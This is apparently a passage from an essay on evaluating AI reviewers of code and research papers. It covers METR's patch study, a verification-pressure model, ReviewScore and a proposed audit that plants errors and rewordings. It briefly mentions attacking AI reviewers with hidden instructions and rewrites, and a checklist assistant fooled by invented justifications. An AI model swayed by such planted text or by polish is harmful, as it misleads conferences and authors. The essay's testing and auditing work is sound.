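The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the AI acceptance rates by 0.68. Even after this adjustment, the AI acceptance rate was 24 percentage points below the test pass rate, and maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

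The 68% baseline comes from 47 patches, so its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 55% to 81%. A rough calculation from METR's figures puts the gap at about 18 points with the lower baseline and 30 with the higher one, so uncertainty in the baseline doesn't account for the whole gap.

Some rejected patches did not fix the problem or broke other code. Others were verbose or did not follow the project's standards. These complaints about code quality are partly about form, which the automated tests do not measure. Here the human reviewers gave form more weight than the automated score did, often with good reason, since other programmers will have to read and change the code later.

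METR does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. The models had one attempt each, while human developers usually revise their work after feedback. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may do better.

### How to judge an AI code reviewer

AI code-review tools comment on a proposed change before a developer accepts it. One way to judge them is the share of their comments that developers act on. Suppose one tool makes 100 comments about names and spacing, and developers act on 80 because each takes a few seconds to fix. Another makes ten comments, and developers act on five, including one about a bug that would have lost customers' orders. The first tool has the higher rate, but the second is probably more useful.

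Developers may also have made some of the changes anyway, just as some reviewers in the ICLR coaching trial revised their reviews without any feedback. A study of a code-review tool needs a similar comparison group to estimate how many changes the tool's comments caused.

The share of real bugs found is a better measure of substance. The collection of Java bugs that Zhao and colleagues used would suit this measure because it contains each program before and after the developers fixed the bug. A good reviewer should report the bug in the first version but not in the second. A tool that reports the same problem in both versions has probably not identified the bug. But the collection includes only bugs that somebody eventually found, and because it is public, a model may have seen the fixes in training.

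## Proposals to score verification instead of form

A code-review tool that flags a bug before it is fixed but not afterward is probably checking the code. You et al. want AI peer-review tools to check papers in a similar way. Many developers instead train or prompt a model to match human reviews and scores. But human reviewers are short of time and judge partly by appearance, so a model that matched their scores perfectly would also reward polish.

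### Verification pressure

In the model described in the first section, scores track a paper's true value more closely as q, the amount of checking, goes up. You and colleagues derive q from what they call verification pressure:

Λ = R × C / B

R is the number of claims a conference receives, C is the effort needed to get decisive evidence about one claim, and B is the amount of checking its reviewers can do. If Λ is 1 or less, the reviewers can check every claim and q is 1. If Λ is greater than 1, q is 1/Λ.

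C depends on both how long the evidence takes to check and how much it settles. A long proof may take months to check but then settles the matter, while a simulation is quick to run but settles little if it leaves out something important about the real world. The model therefore divides the hours by a number between 0 and 1 for how decisive the evidence is. A three-hour check has the same C as a six-hour check that is twice as decisive.

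Suppose a conference receives 1,000 papers with one main claim each, a decisive check takes six hours, and reviewers have 4,800 hours for checking. Λ is then 1.25 and q is 0.8. For the homework paper's author, an hour of polish adds 0.2 × 0.3, or 0.06 points, while an hour of real work adds 0.1. If submissions double, q falls to 0.4 and an hour of polish adds 0.18 points, so an author who wants the highest score stops working on the trial. The conference could reverse this by cutting the time per check to less than 3.6 hours.

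Submissions can grow even faster than that. *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is*, a post by Jessica on a statistics blog, reports that the machine learning journal TMLR used to get 500 submissions about every 60 days and now gets that many every 19 days.

The model also includes a second problem, which You and colleagues call signal shrinkage. As a field matures, real improvements get smaller, so the same error in a reviewer's impression matters more. If the true differences between papers halve, r (the variance of the error divided by that of the true value) rises from 1 to 4. To keep a correlation of 0.9 between score and true value, q would then have to rise from 0.52 to 0.76.

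Much of the result depends on the rule that q equals 1/Λ, which assumes that reviewers pick papers to check at random. A real committee can choose which papers to check. With 2,000 papers and 4,800 hours, reviewers can check 800. If the conference accepts 500, it could select 800 candidates after a quick first look and check them all, so that no unchecked paper gets in. Polish would still help a paper reach the 800, but it would not be enough for acceptance. You et al. acknowledge that committees direct their attention strategically, and they recommend a staged process much like this one.

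The model also assumes that a check reveals a paper's true value. In the model, inconclusive evidence makes a check take more work but never leads reviewers to the wrong answer. In most of the planted-error benchmarks described earlier, AI reviewers missed more than half of the errors, so a conference that relied on them could greatly overestimate q.

You et al. present no measurements, but they suggest that a conference could get some by rerunning the experiments in a sample of papers and comparing the reported gains with the new ones. If the standard deviation across papers is 1 point for the rerun gains and 2 points for the gaps between reported and rerun gains, r is about 4. They also say that a field where scores stay accurate for years despite high verification pressure and a high r would count against the model.

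### Jobs for an AI auditor

You et al. want AI to lower C and raise B. They propose that it link each main claim to its evidence, run short tests for common failures in the code, repeat experiments with different random seeds, and try the method on altered data. Each task leaves a record, such as a log or a list of commands, that a human reviewer can inspect.

Their example is a paper that reports a gain of 0.5% on ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark. A model that imitates reviewers might praise the novelty and ask for more citations. An auditing model would retrain the system with several random seeds to check whether the gain persists.

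They also suggest that conference authors name one primary claim and attach a plan for checking it, because nobody can check ten loosely connected claims well. Conferences could also audit a random sample of accepted papers to discourage results that would not hold up. But You and colleagues want these audits to be corrective rather than punitive, with the outcome published as an addendum. It is hard to deter authors this way, because they would have little to fear from a failed audit.

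### Checking a criticism premise by premise

Reviews also contain checkable claims. *ReviewScore* (Ryu, Jang et al., 2025) defines a point in a review as "misinformed" if it is a question that the reviewed paper already answers, or a criticism that is false or rests on a false premise. Fifteen graduate students spent 244 hours annotating 657 points from reviews of 40 ICLR papers. They judged 26.4% of the questions and 15.2% of the criticisms to be misinformed.

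Take the best criticism in the invented review of the homework paper, that the trial does not show that the app works because the pupils who used it also had an extra lesson. It needs four premises:

- The pupils with the app had an extra weekly lesson.
- The comparison pupils did not.
- An extra lesson can itself raise marks.
- If something other than the app could have raised only one group's marks, the trial does not show that the app works.

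The reviewer stated only the first two premises. In *ReviewScore*, an LLM lists all the premises and translates them into formal logic, and a separate program tests whether the conclusion follows. If the conclusion follows, the LLM judges whether the list is faithful to what the reviewer wrote. The LLM gets up to ten attempts to pass both tests. Ryu and colleagues found that the two tests raised human raters' average score for the lists' faithfulness from 2.9 to 4.5 out of 5.

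A model then rates each premise from 1 to 5, using the paper, the work it cites or general knowledge. A rating of 1 or 2 means the premise is false, and a single false premise makes the criticism misinformed. The model can check the first two premises about the homework trial against the paper. Checking the third requires some knowledge of schools, and the fourth is a principle of fair comparison that no paper could confirm or refute.

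The logic test can pass a list of premises that omits part of the original criticism. In one real review, the reviewer complained that a paper did not show whether its model could break down unfamiliar questions, and also did not explain how the model combined the partial answers. The final list, which Ryu and colleagues present as faithful, contains the first complaint and a premise that either failing means the paper lacks insight. The conclusion follows from these two premises, so the list passes, but the second complaint is missing and nobody would find out if it were false.

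Measured against the annotators' labels, eight LLMs from 2024 and 2025 had F1 scores between 0.38 and 0.48. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of misinformed points a model finds with the share of its flags that are right. Suppose 100 points include 18 misinformed ones, about the rate in this dataset. A model with an F1 of 0.48 that flags 18 points would correctly flag roughly nine misinformed points and miss the other nine. That is too unreliable for penalising a reviewer, but it might be good enough to prompt a second look.

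Breaking criticisms into premises helped. For criticisms with stated reasons, Gemini 2.5 Flash's F1 rose from 0.14 when it rated the whole criticism to 0.47 when it rated the premises. The models did worst on criticisms without reasons, where none scored above 0.24. In about a third of the disagreements over these criticisms, the criticism expressed a value judgment or lacked the support needed to assess it. The annotators also disagreed with each other fairly often, so their labels are an imperfect standard.

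Using *ReviewScore* to grade reviewers would give them an incentive to leave out their reasons. The criticisms with reasons had about four premises each. If each true premise has a 5% chance of being wrongly rated false, and these mistakes are independent, a sound criticism with four premises has a 19% chance of failing. A bare opinion gets only one rating, so it has fewer chances to fail by mistake. The score also covers only what a review contains, so three true remarks about typos would pass even if the reviewer never noticed the extra lesson.

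### Three requirements before deployment

Baumann and colleagues want conferences to meet three requirements before they use AI in reviewing at scale. Conferences would have to test the system against attacks that use automatic rewrites as well as hidden instructions. They would also have to validate its accuracy and show that its false-positive rate is acceptable. Finally, they would have to publish the prompts, the model versions and how they use the output.

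They set no numerical limits, and the right limit on false positives depends on how common serious errors are. If 50 of 1,000 papers contain a serious error, a tool that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 10% of sound papers produces 40 correct flags and 95 false ones, so about 70% of its flags are wrong. Baumann and colleagues cite false-positive rates of up to 35% for current error-finding tools. They think such tools may still help authors check their own drafts, where a false alarm wastes a few minutes and does not affect whether a paper is accepted.

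Disclosing the prompt and model makes the first requirement harder to meet, because authors can test their papers on a copy of the reviewer. But authors can already raise their scores without the prompt, and secrecy would mainly stop outsiders from finding the reviewer's faults. It is therefore sensible to run the attacks assuming that authors know everything the conference has published.

### A first-pass score and noisy decisions

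*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (Georgantas, 2026) tests the accuracy of AIPR, a commercial AI reviewer that Georgantas founded and runs, by comparing its scores with a conference's decisions. Georgantas fixed the hypotheses and main analyses before comparing any score with an outcome, which limits a founder's ability to pick favourable results.

AIPR rates a manuscript from 0 to 100 on novelty, rigour, applicability, clarity and citations, and combines the ratings into one score. Using GPT-5.4-mini, it scored 300 submissions to ICLR 2026, half of them rejected. The AUC for separating accepted from rejected papers was 0.82. The conference had rejected 90% of the papers in the lowest-scoring fifth. Georgantas claims only that a low score is a good reason for a person to look at the paper again.

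On 100 of the papers, AIPR with the larger GPT-5.4 reached an AUC of 0.87. The same model with a one-paragraph prompt reached 0.80, and the difference was not statistically significant. Georgantas concludes that most of the judgment comes from the model and that AIPR adds reliability. When the tools scored ten papers repeatedly, AIPR's scores for the same paper typically varied by 0.7 points and the simple prompt's by 2.8. But AIPR's scores also fall within a narrow range. Dividing all of a tool's scores by four would make them four times as stable without making them more informative. A fairer comparison would divide each tool's variation on the same paper by how much its scores differ between papers.

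The larger problem is using human judgments as the standard. ICLR's decisions are noisy, so Georgantas also compared the AI scores with the average human rating and found a correlation of 0.52 on the 300 papers. If the score and the rating each had a correlation of 0.71 with a paper's substance, and their errors were unrelated, their correlation with each other would be about 0.5. If both instead consisted of equal parts substance and the same polish, each would still have a correlation of 0.71 with substance, but they would agree perfectly. Random noise in the human ratings therefore makes the AI score look worse than it is, while a shared bias toward polish makes it look better, and a correlation of 0.52 doesn't show how much of each is present.

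Some of Georgantas's results suggest that polish affects AIPR's scores. AIPR's ratings for rigour and clarity had a correlation of 0.73, the highest of any pair, though this may be because careful researchers write more clearly. One rejected paper scored 77 because it was well written and well executed, while a human reviewer called its method an arguably trivial combination of existing ones. Scores correlated only weakly with word count (0.20). Georgantas acknowledges that some of the human ratings may have come from LLMs, in which case the study partly measures whether AI agrees with AI.

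### An audit with four versions of each paper

An experiment avoids the noisy decisions, because whoever runs it knows which version of a paper is worse. A conference could carry one out on 200 papers whose authors have agreed to take part:

1. An LLM rewords each paper, and a person confirms that every claim, number and caveat is still there.
2. The organisers plant one serious error in the original. Two specialists confirm that it is serious and that a reader could find it from the paper alone.
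3. The organisers plant the same error in the reworded version.
4. The AI reviewer scores all four versions several times without knowing which is which, and the organisers record whether each review identifies the error.

Suppose the rewording adds 0.45 points, as the rewrites by Baumann and colleagues did (although some of those added invented content, which this audit would forbid). Suppose also that the error removes 0.20. This second figure is invented, as is the starting score of 5:

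| Version | Average score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| As submitted | 5.00 | n/a |
| Reworded | 5.45 | +0.45 |
| With a serious error | 4.80 | −0.20 |
| Reworded, with the error | 5.25 | +0.25 |

The wording raises the reviewer's score by more than twice as much as the error lowers it, so an author could more than make up for a serious mistake with a 25-cent rewrite.

The last row assumes that the two effects are additive, but they may interact. A reviewer might catch the error more easily in clearer prose, or overlook it because the prose is so confident. The organisers should therefore score that version too. If the change in score has a standard deviation of 1 point across papers, 200 papers give a margin of error of about 0.14 points, which is small enough to distinguish a change of +0.25 from zero.

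The organisers should decide in advance what counts as a pass, and a small wording effect is not enough by itself. A reviewer that gives every paper a 5 is unaffected by rewording, but it also doesn't penalise errors. On ICLR's ten-point scale, an error penalty of 0.20 would rarely change a decision. A correction for style, like the one used for chatbot rankings, might remove much of the 0.45 wording effect but would not increase the error penalty.

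Averaging the penalty over all planted defects could also hide a weakness. In a sound version of the homework paper, a factual defect might be changing the gain in the text to 4.1 when the table gives 3.5. A judgment defect might be adding a sentence that says the pupils with the app had an extra weekly lesson. A reviewer that takes off 0.40 for the first defect and nothing for the second would have the same average penalty as one that takes off 0.20 for each.

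Scoring each version three times would take 2,400 reviews. AAAI paid under a dollar per review, and at that price the computing would cost far less than the specialists, who would need 200 hours if they spent half an hour on each error. The conference would also have to repeat the audit whenever it changed the model or the prompt, ideally with new errors, because developers could train a reviewer to catch the old ones.

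### Judgment, cost and new targets

Some defects are much easier to check for than others. Software can recalculate an average or look up a reference, but rerunning an analysis can't show whether the question was worth asking. If a conference starts rewarding papers for passing checks, the multitask problem from the first section returns, with careful arithmetic in place of polish, though careful arithmetic is at least worth having. If software does the routine checks, human reviewers have more time to ask whether the comparison was fair, unless the conference gives them more papers.

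Decisive checks can take a lot of time and resources. You et al. point out that evidence about rare car accidents needs enormous amounts of testing, and that repeating a materials experiment can take months. They concede that audits with heavy computing needs could disadvantage poorer research groups, and suggest shared facilities and tests that need few resources. But those tests will mostly cover what is already easy to check.

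Authors can also optimize for passing a check. You et al. warn that verification could become a ritual, and mention the NeurIPS checklist assistant that gave full marks to invented justifications. They trust a test that runs and leaves a log more than a paragraph of explanation, which seems right. But an author could still choose a primary claim that is true, easy to check and not very interesting.

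Jessica argues in a post that authors can game any automated check that directs reviewers' attention. Jessica separates integrity checks, such as looking for fake references or missing code, from checks that stand in for scientific quality, such as whether the authors registered their plan in advance or found a statistically significant result. The second kind can help start a discussion, but making it a requirement encourages authors to display rigour and neglect work that earns no credit, such as better theory or exploratory research.

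This is partly an objection to Baumann and colleagues, who make resistance to gaming a condition for automating reviews. But they ask only that a system not be trivially easy to manipulate, and an audit can measure how much an author gains from a trick even if no system eliminates that gain. Jessica proposes that developers state what they assume each signal shows about a paper. For example, a conference that reran experiments with new seeds would have to say that it expects results that survive the rerun to hold up more often in later work. Researchers could then test that assumption on papers from earlier years.
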